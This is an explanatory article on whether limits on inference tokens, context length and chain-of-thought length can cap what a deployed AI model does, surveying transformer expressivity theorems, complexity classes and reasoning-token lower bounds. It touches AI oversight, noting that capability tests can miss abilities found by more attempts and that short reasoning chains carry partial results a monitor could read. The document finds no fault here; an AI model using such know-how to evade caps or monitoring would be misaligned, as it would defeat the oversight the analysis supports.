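# Limits on inference compute, context length and chain of thought as bounds on what a deployed AI model can do

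## What an inference budget limits

An inference budget is the amount of computation an AI model may use on a task during inference, which means running the model after training. The budget is usually measured in tokens, short pieces of text (such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks) that a language model reads or writes as single items. Companies cap tokens to control cost and speed, and researchers cap them to compare models on equal terms. Some people who work on AI safety think a cap might also hold a deployed model below some level of ability, since some work takes more computation than the cap would allow. Whether they are right depends on what the cap counts and what kind of evidence links it to ability.

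### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

Almost all large language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they work. The model turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted mix of information from itself and the positions before it, and then a small neural network transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final position's vector to choose the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

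In the standard design, a model has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot do more steps of processing on a harder question within one pass. A model with 80 layers applies all 80 whether it is asked for the capital of France or the factors of a 300-digit number.

The model can write more tokens, though. It appends each new token to its input and runs another pass on the longer text, so it can use what it wrote in earlier passes. To multiply 47 by 86, a model might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760, then that 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two. The intermediate tokens that a model writes and reads back before it answers are its chain of thought, or chain for short. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers that can write a chain are strictly more powerful than transformers that must answer at once. How much more powerful they are depends on how long the chain may be.

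The prompt, the chain of thought and the answer must all fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process in one forward pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

### What a token costs

A parameter, or weight, is a number that a model learns in training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts about two operations per parameter for each token a model processes, one multiplication and one addition. Many recent models route each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters used for that token, called active parameters, count. The rule applies both to tokens the model reads and to tokens it writes, and *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) multiplies twice the parameter count by their total. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes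 1 million tokens therefore does about $2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{6} = 2 \times 10^{17}$ operations.

That figure leaves out attention, whose cost grows with the amount of text already in the context. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) gives the extra cost of writing $n$ tokens after a prompt of $T$ tokens as

$$4Ld\left(nT + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)$$

operations, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the model's width, the length of its vectors. The bracket adds up, over all the new tokens, how many earlier tokens each one attends to. Take 80 layers and a width of 10,000, which in a standard design comes to roughly 100 billion parameters. Writing a million tokens in one context then costs about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations for attention alone, eight times what the simple rule gives for everything else. Writing the same million tokens in 100 separate contexts of 10,000 tokens costs only $1.6 \times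 10^{16}$ for attention, less than a tenth of the rule's figure.

Attention uses about as much compute as the rest of the model when the context is twelve times as long as the model's width, which here would be 120,000 tokens. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) repeats a common rule of thumb that attention is a small part of the compute at any context shorter than this, but that is only true well below this length. Designs in which each token attends to only part of the earlier text use less compute for attention.

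So a cap on tokens limits computation, but in this example a million tokens can require eight times as much computation in one arrangement as in another.

### Which quantity a limit caps

The simplest limit is a maximum number of tokens per call, where a call is one request to the model and its reply. It limits only that reply, because the caller can send the reply back and ask the model to continue. Agents are designed to work this way. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a program that runs code, while the surrounding software (the scaffold) calls the model repeatedly. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including all its model calls and tool results, so a cap on tokens per trajectory limits the whole attempt. How tight that cap is depends on whether it counts the tokens sent to the model or only those the model writes. If the scaffold makes 50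 calls with 100,000 tokens of history in each, it sends the model 5 million tokens, though the model may write only 50,000.

The context window limits how much text the model can process at once, but not the total over a task, because a scaffold can summarise or drop old text and continue. Some providers also offer an effort setting, which lets users ask for longer or shorter reasoning. This is an even looser limit because it changes how long the model typically reasons without necessarily setting a hard maximum.

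An inference budget also limits the number of attempts a model can make, which matters most when answers are easy to check, for example with a proof checker. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, 50 attempts produce at least one solution with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, about 92%, without using more tokens per attempt.

A cap on spending per user limits all of this at once. How many tokens the money buys depends on the model and its price at the time. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published by OpenAI, presents results found by an unreleased model, and the budget was given in dollars. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read it as less than $2,000 of tokens per problem, at the prices of a different model that was already on sale.

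### Serial and parallel computation

Two tasks can need the same number of operations and still differ in how much extra hardware speeds them up. Many workers can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding pairs at the same time, then pairing and adding the results until one number is left. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the step before. An example is scrambling the digits of a number by a fixed rule, then scrambling the result, and so on for a thousand steps. Unless the rule has some special structure, a thousand workers can do this no faster than one.

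When an 80-layer transformer reads a million-token prompt, it processes all the positions in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent steps is 80 layers. When it writes a million tokens, each pass has to wait for the token from the previous pass, so the chain is 80 million layers long. The rule of two operations per parameter per token gives $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations in both cases. A budget set in operations or total tokens therefore doesn't capture this difference, which may determine whether the model succeeds at a serial task.

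Nobody can reliably tell whether a task is serial by looking at it. In bipartite matching, the task is to pair off everyone in two groups of $n$ people, given a list of who would accept whom. Textbook methods solve it step by step. From the 1980s until June 2026, nobody knew whether many processors could solve it quickly without making random choices. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf showed that they can. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows like a power of the logarithm of $n$. Although that growth is very slow, the number of layers in a single forward pass does not grow at all.

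### Four complexity classes

Complexity theory makes this precise by sorting problems into classes according to how the resources they need grow with input length. Some of these classes are defined using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into a yes or no. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input length, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$.

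- AC0 holds the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Adding two numbers is in it.
- TC0 allows majority gates as well, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, and so can multiply and sort.
- Logarithmic space, or L, holds the problems that an ordinary computer can solve when its working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length, enough to keep a few counters or pointers into the input.
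- P holds the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, with no such limit on memory.

Each class contains the one above it, but only TC0 has been proved larger than the class above it. Deciding whether most bits of an input are 1 is in TC0, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that it is not in AC0. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) gives another example of a problem in that gap, a puzzle in which deciding whether a solution exists comes down to comparing two counts. Whether L is larger than TC0, and P larger than L, is unknown. Kolaitis and Sengupta state that no one has even ruled out that TC0 equals P.

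This matters for inference budgets because theorists use TC0 to model one forward pass, while a chain of polynomial length brings a transformer up to P. If the two classes were equal, the usual argument that serial tasks need a chain would fail. Most researchers expect them to differ, but a similar expectation in complexity theory was recently reported to be wrong. Since 1999 a large body of work had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026.

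A month later, a major proof in the other direction showed that two classes, VP and VNP, differ. Both concern computations built only from addition and multiplication. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more hopeful, and now expects a proof before long that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Whether P equals NP is a different question from whether TC0 equals P, but progress on one could well produce tools for the other.

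Even where these classes are known to differ, the result applies only indirectly to a deployed model, because the classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit and the model has a fixed context window. Only finitely many inputs fit into 256,000 tokens, and a constant-depth circuit could store the answer to every one of them. Such a circuit would be impractically large, so the theory keeps some practical relevance. But it takes further work to determine the input length at which a particular model must fail.

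### Three claims about what a model cannot do

Let $X$ be a task and $B$ a budget. Someone who says that a capped model can't do $X$ might mean any of these:

1. No model of this kind can do $X$ within $B$.
2. This model cannot do $X$ within $B$.
3. This model did not do $X$ within $B$ when somebody tested it.

A claim about every model of a kind covers all possible parameter settings, including those that no training run will ever find. Some such claims are trivially true. For example, no model with a cap of 1,000 output tokens can write out a 2,000-token program in one call. Other claims require a theorem. A transformer that answers in a single pass and stores each number in a fixed number of bits stays inside AC0, so no such transformer can decide majority correctly at every input length. Going beyond results like that soon becomes very hard. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears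 the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Proving that P differs from NP would require showing that no efficient algorithm, including a neural network with any possible set of weights, can solve problems like this. A theorem of this type also rules out only perfect performance, so a transformer that gets majority wrong on close counts could still be right nearly all the time.

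A claim that a particular model cannot do a task within an inference budget $B$ fixes the model's parameters but must hold for every prompt and every scaffold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can establish the claim by trying them all. Models also usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, and unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, any text has some minute chance of appearing, including a correct solution. To be usable, the claim must therefore be that success within $B$ is rarer than some stated rate, whatever the prompt.

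A test result covers only what the testers tried. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) adds that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. It might have solved some of the others with a larger budget, or with another try at the same budget. Failures often go unpublished, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent the same amount of money on without getting a solution. Testers can also miss an ability that users later find by making more attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a user who then makes 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

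Testers can learn much more by varying the budget than from one failure at one budget. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that, after one of the company's models disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, the company measured how often its models succeeded on that problem with different amounts of computation. The resulting curve still describes only those models, with that elicitation (the effort that testers make to bring out a model's best performance), on a problem that a model had already solved.

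A theorem about all models of a kind applies to each model of that kind, and a true limit on one model predicts its test results. Neither inference works in reverse. One success within $B$ refutes all three claims, but no number of failures proves that this model cannot do $X$, let alone that no model of its kind can. A capability ceiling is a level of ability that a deployed system cannot exceed while a stated limit holds, so a record of failures is not enough to establish one. The central question about inference budgets is which of the three claims, if any, can support such a ceiling for tasks that people care about.

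## What transformers can compute as the chain grows longer

To study this question, theorists treat a transformer as a machine that reads a string of $n$ tokens and answers yes or no. They let the chain of thought grow with the input, for example to $n$ or $n^2$ tokens, and ask which problems the model could then solve without error, given the best possible weights.

In the first result, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if its chain has no length limit. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time before moving left or right, and a fixed table of rules. It can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so computer scientists call a system that can imitate every Turing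 machine "Turing complete".

Later work studied chains of limited length. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer of constant size can solve certain mathematical and decision-making problems if it writes out the derivation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) worked out in general what transformers can compute with chains of different lengths, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for models that store numbers in a fixed number of bits. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) showed that the known limit on what a single forward pass can compute holds even at very high numerical precision. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues,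 2025) proved that transformers with the kind of attention used in real models are Turing-complete.

These theorems differ in what they assume about precision and attention. Precision is the number of bits the model uses to store each internal number. Deployed models use 16 or even 8 bits, but most of the theorems let the number grow with $\log n$, because a model needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store a position in an input of $n$ tokens (20 bits for a million tokens). Real models use softmax attention, which gives every earlier position at least a little weight. Many proofs instead use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. In the averaging version, tied positions share the weight equally. Hard attention makes proofs easier because the model can fetch one earlier token exactly.

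| Chain length | Precision | Attention | Problems the model can solve | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Softmax | Only problems in AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| None | Up to polynomial in $n$ | Softmax | Only problems in TC0 | Chiang |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Proportional to $\log n$ | Softmax | Only problems in TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Proportional to $n$ | Proportional to $\log n$ | Averaging hard | Everything a Turing machine solves in linear time, and nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ steps | Merrill and Sabharwal |
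| Polynomial in $n$ | Proportional to $\log n$ | Averaging hard | Exactly the problems in P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Hard | Everything computable | Pérez and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Grows with the logarithm of the chain | Softmax | Everything computable | Jiang and colleagues |

### A single pass as a shallow circuit

The proof that one forward pass stays inside TC0 replaces each layer with a circuit. A layer multiplies vectors by matrices, computes attention scores, exponentiates them, divides each result by the total, takes a weighted average and then applies a small network. Chiang shows that threshold circuits of constant depth can do all the arithmetic this needs. They can add, compare, multiply and divide two numbers. Less obviously, they can also add or multiply together $n$ numbers without getting deeper as $n$ grows. The circuit computes exponentials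 from the first terms of a Taylor series, which needs only sums and products.

So a circuit of some fixed depth can compute each layer. If that depth were 40 gates, an 80-layer model would need a circuit of depth 3,200, whether the input had ten tokens or ten million. A longer input makes the circuit wider, but the number of gates stays polynomial in the input length.

The difficult step is adding many floating-point numbers, since one might be so much larger than another that writing both out in full would take too many bits. Chiang groups numbers of similar size and adds each group exactly. The largest group then determines the total, and only the next largest can affect how it rounds. The proof works even when the precision is polynomial in $n$, so increasing precision up to that level doesn't let a model compute anything outside TC0.

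Chiang computes sums exactly and rounds once at the end. Li and colleagues round after every addition, which is closer to what hardware does. With a fixed number of bits, this limits the model to AC0, so it can no longer count. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a running total of ones never passes 256. Hardware often keeps running totals in 32 bits, where this happens only at about 16.8 million. Most models' context windows hold fewer tokens than that, so this limit may never affect them.

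### Why a logarithmic chain adds so little

Suppose the model writes $T$ intermediate tokens, each either 0 or 1, so there are $2^T$ possible chains. A circuit can hold a separate copy of the model for each chain, and each copy can check in parallel whether every token in its chain is the one the model would have written after the preceding tokens. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the corresponding answer. Li and colleagues point out that this adds only constant depth. However, the circuit's size grows by a factor of about $2^T$. If $T = c\log_2 n$, that factor is $n^c$, which is still polynomial, but if $T = n$, it is exponential and the argument fails.

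Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser limit for such chains (logarithmic space), and they knew of no concrete problem where a logarithmic chain helps. But 20 tokens of reasoning may still be useful on a million-token input, because they let an 80-layer model perform about 1,600 dependent steps instead of 80. The circuit that avoids using these tokens needs about a million times as many gates, an increase that complexity theory ignores but that would matter to anyone building it.

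### A chain that records a computation

Longer chains help because the model can use them as a log. In the proof that transformers can imitate Turing machines, each token records one step of the machine: the state it enters, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. The chain never contains a copy of the tape. To write the next token, a forward pass has to work out which symbol is now under the head:

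1. It adds up all the moves so far, with +1 for right and −1 for left, to get the head's position.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that position.
3. It takes the symbol that the machine wrote in that step. If there was no such step, the cell still holds its original content.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now back at cell 1, so it reads the symbol it wrote there in its second step. The model's small network then looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and the model writes the next token.

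Pérez and colleagues devised this method for a transformer with a separate component for reading the input, and they needed numbers of unlimited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal made it work for the decoder-only design of today's language models, with logarithmic precision. Their main difficulty was that attention computes averages. At token $i$ the first step yields $h/i$ where the model needs the head position $h$, so two visits to the same cell show up as different fractions. Their solution is to form the vector $(x, y, -x, -y)$ and scale it to length 1. Call the result $\phi(x,y)$. It depends only on the ratio of $x$ to $y$ (for positive $y$), and therefore

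$$\phi(h/i,\ 1/i) = \phi(h, 1).$$

The inner product of two such vectors is 1 when the head positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise. Hard attention can then pick out the matching steps, and an extra term in the score makes it choose the latest one. The construction also needs a slightly unusual form of normalisation, and each position must attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. Standard models differ on both points, and they use softmax instead of hard attention.

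So a chain of $t$ tokens is enough for $t$ steps of a Turing machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer. There are $n+t$ tokens to process, and each attends to at most $n+t$ tokens, which comes to about $(n+t)^2$ short calculations. Write TIME$(t)$ for the problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to $t$, and CoT$(t)$ for those that some transformer solves with a chain of $t$ tokens. Then

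$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(n^2 + t^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. If $t$ is polynomial in $n$, both ends are polynomial, and this is why polynomial chains give exactly P. The limit on the right holds for standard normalisation and masking too.

With a linear chain, the gap between the lower and upper bounds is wider. A transformer can then recognise every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading from left to right. Merrill and Sabharwal doubted that it could also recognise every context-free language, a class that includes nested structures such as brackets within brackets, because that would imply a general parsing method that takes roughly quadratic time. The fastest known method takes as long as multiplying two $n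 \times n$ matrices, which until this year meant about $n^{2.37}$ steps. Computational Complexity lists a way to multiply them in $n^{2.25+\epsilon}$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is as small as one likes, among the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. This is still slower than quadratic time, so the reason for doubt remains, but the difference is smaller and a faster algorithm could eliminate it.

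Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different proof. Each token is the output of one gate in a circuit, so a chain of $T$ tokens can evaluate a circuit with $T$ gates, even at fixed precision. However, they store the circuit's wiring in the model's position encodings, the vectors that represent each token's position. The proof therefore uses a different transformer for each problem and each input length, and much of the solution is already in the weights.

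### Unlimited chains and realistic attention

An unlimited chain of thought doesn't by itself guarantee much computational power. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied models with softmax attention, fixed precision, no position encodings and no limit on output length. If such a model never stops, its output eventually repeats a fixed sequence of distinct tokens. These models can determine whether the input contains exactly five *a*'s, but not whether it contains more *a*'s than *b*'s.

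Softmax is hard to use for exact lookup because the small weights on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. Jiang and colleagues instead use counting, which softmax does well, to simulate a counter machine. Such a machine has only a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, but it is Turing complete because a whole tape can be written as one very large number. To handle arbitrary input strings, the model also needs relative position encodings, which adjust attention scores according to the distance between tokens. Without them, it can't recognise palindromes.

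This kind of Turing completeness has almost no bearing on a model with a token budget, because the chain becomes too long. The model finds a counter's value by counting tokens, so storing a huge number takes a huge number of tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) reports that the chain's length is exponential in the number of steps the original Turing machine takes. If each step doubled the chain, a million tokens would cover about 20 steps.

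Brösamle and Eckstein's own theorem is closer to practice. They let the number of layers and the width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and they keep attention scores far enough apart that softmax behaves almost like hard attention. The length of the chain then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and they calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. A model of fixed size is still limited to a fixed number of steps, though that number can be very large.

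### An example: tracking five objects through n swaps

Five objects, A to E, are in a row. The input is a list of $n$ instructions, each of which swaps the objects in two positions. The task is to find the final order.

With a chain, the model writes one token per swap. There are 120 possible orders of five objects, so a vocabulary of 120 tokens is enough. For four swaps, the chain looks like this:

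| Instruction | Token written |
|---|---|
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | BCEDA |
| Swap positions 1 and 4 | DCEBA |

In each pass, the model reads the latest order from the chain and the next swap from the input, then looks up the resulting order in a table. With 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, the table has 1,200 entries. Every swap uses the same lookup, so later swaps are no harder than earlier ones.

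Without a chain, the model has to compute the final order from the list of swaps within its fixed number of layers. It can combine the swaps in pairs, as it can when adding numbers, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 is one rearrangement of three positions. Repeated pairing handles a thousand swaps in ten rounds, but the number of rounds grows with $\log n$, so any fixed number of layers is too few once there are enough swaps.

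There is probably no method for tracking five objects whose depth stays constant as $n$ grows. Mathematicians call this task the word problem for the group $S_5$. (Strictly, the word problem allows any rearrangement as an instruction, but at most four swaps produce any rearrangement, so swaps alone are no easier.) In 1986 David Barrington proved that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve with logarithmic depth and gates of at most two inputs. TC0 lies inside NC1. If a one-pass transformer of the kind in the table could track five objects for every $n$, the two classes would be equal, and most researchers believe they are not. Constant depth is enough to track four objects.

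If TC0 and NC1 differ, a single pass can't even be right most of the time on long random lists of rearrangements, whereas theorems of this kind usually rule out only perfect performance. Any list can be made completely random by following each rearrangement with a random one and undoing that at the start of the next. Undoing the last random rearrangement then recovers the original answer. A circuit that got more than half of random lists right could therefore solve any list by trying many versions randomized this way and taking the most common answer, which a single pass can't do if the two classes differ.

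The theorem applies only to long sequences of swaps, and it doesn't give the length at which a model must fail. If each round of combining took four layers, an 80-layer model could do 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. Brösamle and Eckstein construct transformers that work this way and recognise any regular language up to a chosen length with no chain. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a large model must fail at a thousand swaps in one pass. Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut, such as squaring a number repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are unknown. Nobody knows how to do that in a few rounds, so a model with a fixed number of layers could fail at tasks like this at quite ordinary lengths.

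Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object task. The models did well with a chain of partial results, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. To check whether the chain had helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained another set to predict the partial results without being able to write them down and read them back. Those models also did poorly. The experiment fits the theorem, but it used shallow networks and doesn't show what a much deeper one would learn.

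### Which of these limits depend on conjectures

As of December 2026, no one appears to have proved that TC0 differs from NC1, or even from P. The AI-written proofs from that autumn, including the one separating VP from VNP, did not settle either question. Another of these proofs, which Computational Complexity highlighted in October, shows that random choices add nothing to what a computer can do in logarithmic space, so classes that might have been different are the same.

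A chain of thought provably lets a fixed-precision transformer compute more, and the proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture. No AC0 circuit can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, so a fixed-precision transformer without a chain cannot either. With one token of reasoning per input token, the task becomes trivial.

Merrill and Sabharwal's bound implies another limit. A single pass through a transformer of fixed size takes about $n^2$ steps. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that some problems solvable in $n^3$ steps can't be solved in about $n^2$. No single pass can solve those problems, even if TC0 turns out to equal P, because a fixed transformer does far less computation than the largest circuits in TC0. Similarly, a chain of $n^2$ tokens takes at most about $n^4$ steps, so it can't solve every problem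 that a chain of $n^5$ tokens can.

This is the closest theory comes to proving that a token budget limits what a model can do, but the problems it covers are artificial. A typical one is to determine what a given program would answer after $n^3$ steps when run on its own text. The argument doesn't apply to tracking five objects, because an ordinary computer does that in about $n$ steps.

### What weights could do and what training finds

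The impossibility results hold for every setting of the weights, so training can't get around them. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that this doesn't mean a transformer can learn to use its chain effectively. The constructions are closer to hand-written programs than to anything training is likely to produce.

The theorems can still be a rough guide to what training achieves, depending on their assumptions. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search method. Models that kept the whole search in one chain failed beyond a certain length. In the older theorems, precision grows with the chain, which suggests that storing numbers in more bits should help, but going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Larger models did better, as Brösamle and Eckstein's own theorem had suggested.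 But they note that transformers are hard to train on some tasks that are solvable in principle according to their theorem.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that, for the problems their construction covers, a learner that sees all inputs up to some sufficient length will find a model that works at every length. But their learner is an idealised procedure that searches for the simplest transformer that fits the data, whereas real models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors.

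Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a changing state with a chain of thought, including in cases as hard as anything in NC1. If exactly one instruction leads from any given state to any other, as with turns of a six-position dial, a model trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. But when the task is to follow one object through a series of shuffles, many shuffles move that object to the same place. Attention then spreads over irrelevant instructions, and the model can solve only problems a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

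In the same study, training a model on its own chains extended the range of problem lengths it could solve. The model solves problems somewhat longer than those it has trained on, trains on the resulting chains, and repeats the process. Each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum the setting allows. So when a trained model fails on long problems, the cause may be the lengths it trained on, and further training could fix that without allowing it more tokens per step.

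## How many reasoning tokens particular tasks need

A cap of $B$ tokens rules out a task only if the task needs more than $B$ tokens. Showing this requires proving a lower bound, meaning that no chain of thought of up to $B$ tokens would work, whatever the model's weights. Finding a longer chain that works does not prove a lower bound, because a shorter one may also work.

One way to prove that a task needs many reasoning tokens is to prove that every algorithm for it takes a long time. A transformer that reads $n$ tokens and writes $T$ does only about $(n+T)^2$ steps of work, so a task that takes every algorithm at least $n^6$ steps needs a chain of about $n^3$ tokens. Such time bounds are hard to prove because they must rule out every faster algorithm, and Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that hardly anyone has proved one above linear for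 a specific problem. A linear bound doesn't help, because the model already does more work than that when it reads the prompt. Researchers have therefore looked for bounds that depend on how transformers work, usually with a simplified version of attention.

### Hard attention

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied models with hard attention, in which each attention head reads exactly one position. (A head is one of several attention operations that a layer runs side by side.) Their main example is parity, which is whether a string of $n$ bits has an even number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing one running result per bit. They proved that under hard attention the chain of thought for parity must grow in proportion to $n$.

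An attention head reads only one position, but it chooses that position by comparing scores across the whole input, so every bit can influence the choice. For example, to decide whether all $n$ bits are 1, a single head can search for a 0, and the model needs no chain of thought.

The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads mostly attend to those bits, and each value inside the network depends on only a few of the bits left free. Each token in the chain then also depends on only a few free bits, and fixing those bits fixes the token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this procedure can fix every token in the chain, and therefore the answer, while some bits are still free. Flipping any one of these free bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on either the original string or the flipped one.

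The same method gives linear bounds for multiplication, finding a median and graph reachability (whether a path of one-way links leads from one given point to another). It also covers every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input. Under hard attention, each task of this last kind needs either no chain of thought or one that grows at least linearly. Tracking five objects through $n$ swaps, for example, needs a linear chain.

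A chain of thought whose length must grow linearly with the input can still be short. In the proof, each chain token accounts for up to $c \times H \times L$ input bits, where $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $L$ is the number of layers and $c$ depends on both. With 64 heads and 80 layers, $H \times L$ is 5,120. Even if $c$ were only 1, the proof would show only that a million-bit input needs at least about 200 tokens. In experiments, Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on parity with some of the partial results left out. The models still succeeded when they wrote every third result, but not when they wrote many fewer.

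Nobody has proved the parity bound for the softmax attention that real models use. Some theoretical transformers can compute parity in a single pass, but training doesn't produce such weights for long inputs, apparently because flipping any bit changes the answer. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve these tasks with a much shorter chain.

They also proved that, under hard attention, a model that writes only filler before its answer, such as a row of dots, needs more than any polynomial number of tokens to compute parity. The useful chain is short because its tokens carry partial results, which a monitor could in principle read.

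### Limited bandwidth

Tomlinson and colleagues start from a different restriction, on how much information can move through a model while it produces one token. Their abstraction, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), splits the text at any point into a prefix and a suffix. Positions in the prefix can't attend to later ones, so the prefix is processed independently of the suffix. The suffix then receives an $a$-bit summary of the prefix, plus $b$ individual prefix tokens that it selects by attention. Computation on either side of the split is unlimited. A task is BAPO-easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for every input length and every split.

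Parity is easy by this standard, because the summary only has to record whether the prefix has an even or odd number of 1s, which takes one bit. Majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s) is hard, because the summary has to record the difference between the number of 1s and 0s in the prefix, which takes more bits as the input grows.

A chain helps because each new token gives the model another summary and another choice of tokens to read. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that majority still needs a chain of length proportional to $n$. They construct two inputs that have different answers but give the model the same summary and selected tokens at every step. The model therefore writes the same short chain for both and gets one of them wrong.

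They proved similar bounds for graph reachability and for a matching task, in which the model must decide whether two earlier numbers in a list, added to the last one, make a multiple of a given number. The table compares all these bounds with the shortest chains that the two studies construct, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Model of attention | Minimum chain | Chain that works |
|---|---|---|---|
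| Parity of $n$ bits | Hard | $n$ | $n$ |
| Middle digit of a product of two $n$-digit numbers | Hard | $n$ | $n \log n$, for the whole product |
| Median of $n$ numbers | Hard | $n$ | $n$ |
| Reachability with $m$ links and $v$ points | Hard | $m \log v$ | $m \log v$ |
| Majority of $n$ bits | BAPO | $n$ | $n \log n$ |
| Matching among $n$ numbers | BAPO | $n$ | $n$ |
| Reachability with $m$ links and $v$ points | BAPO | $m$ | $v^2$ |

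The extra logarithm for reachability under hard attention comes from the input format. Amiri and colleagues write each link as two binary numbers, so $m \log v$ is the length of the input. Tomlinson and colleagues use one token per link.

The two approaches give different results for parity, which needs a chain of thought that grows linearly with input length under hard attention but needs none in the BAPO model. Majority needs a linear chain in the BAPO model, but a softmax transformer with enough precision can solve it in one pass by averaging all the bits and checking whether the result is above one half. These bounds therefore apply to a real model only to the extent that their simplifying assumptions hold for it.

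The BAPO model also can't produce a bound much above $n$. If the chain copies out the input, one side of any cut contains a complete copy, and because computation within each side is unrestricted, that side can solve any problem, even one that no computer can solve. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore find the working chains in the table using a stricter version of the model, in which the same limits apply to computing the summary. They don't know whether any task needs more than a linear chain in that version.

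Some BAPO-hard tasks need only a short chain of thought. For example, if each entry in a list of $n$ numbers gives the position of another entry, a model can follow $k$ of these pointers by writing $k$ tokens, however long the list is.

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on majority, matching and reachability, with 500 problems at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. As problem size increased, the model's accuracy soon fell to chance without reasoning, but it was almost always right with reasoning on, at every effort setting. The number of reasoning tokens it used grew roughly linearly with problem size.

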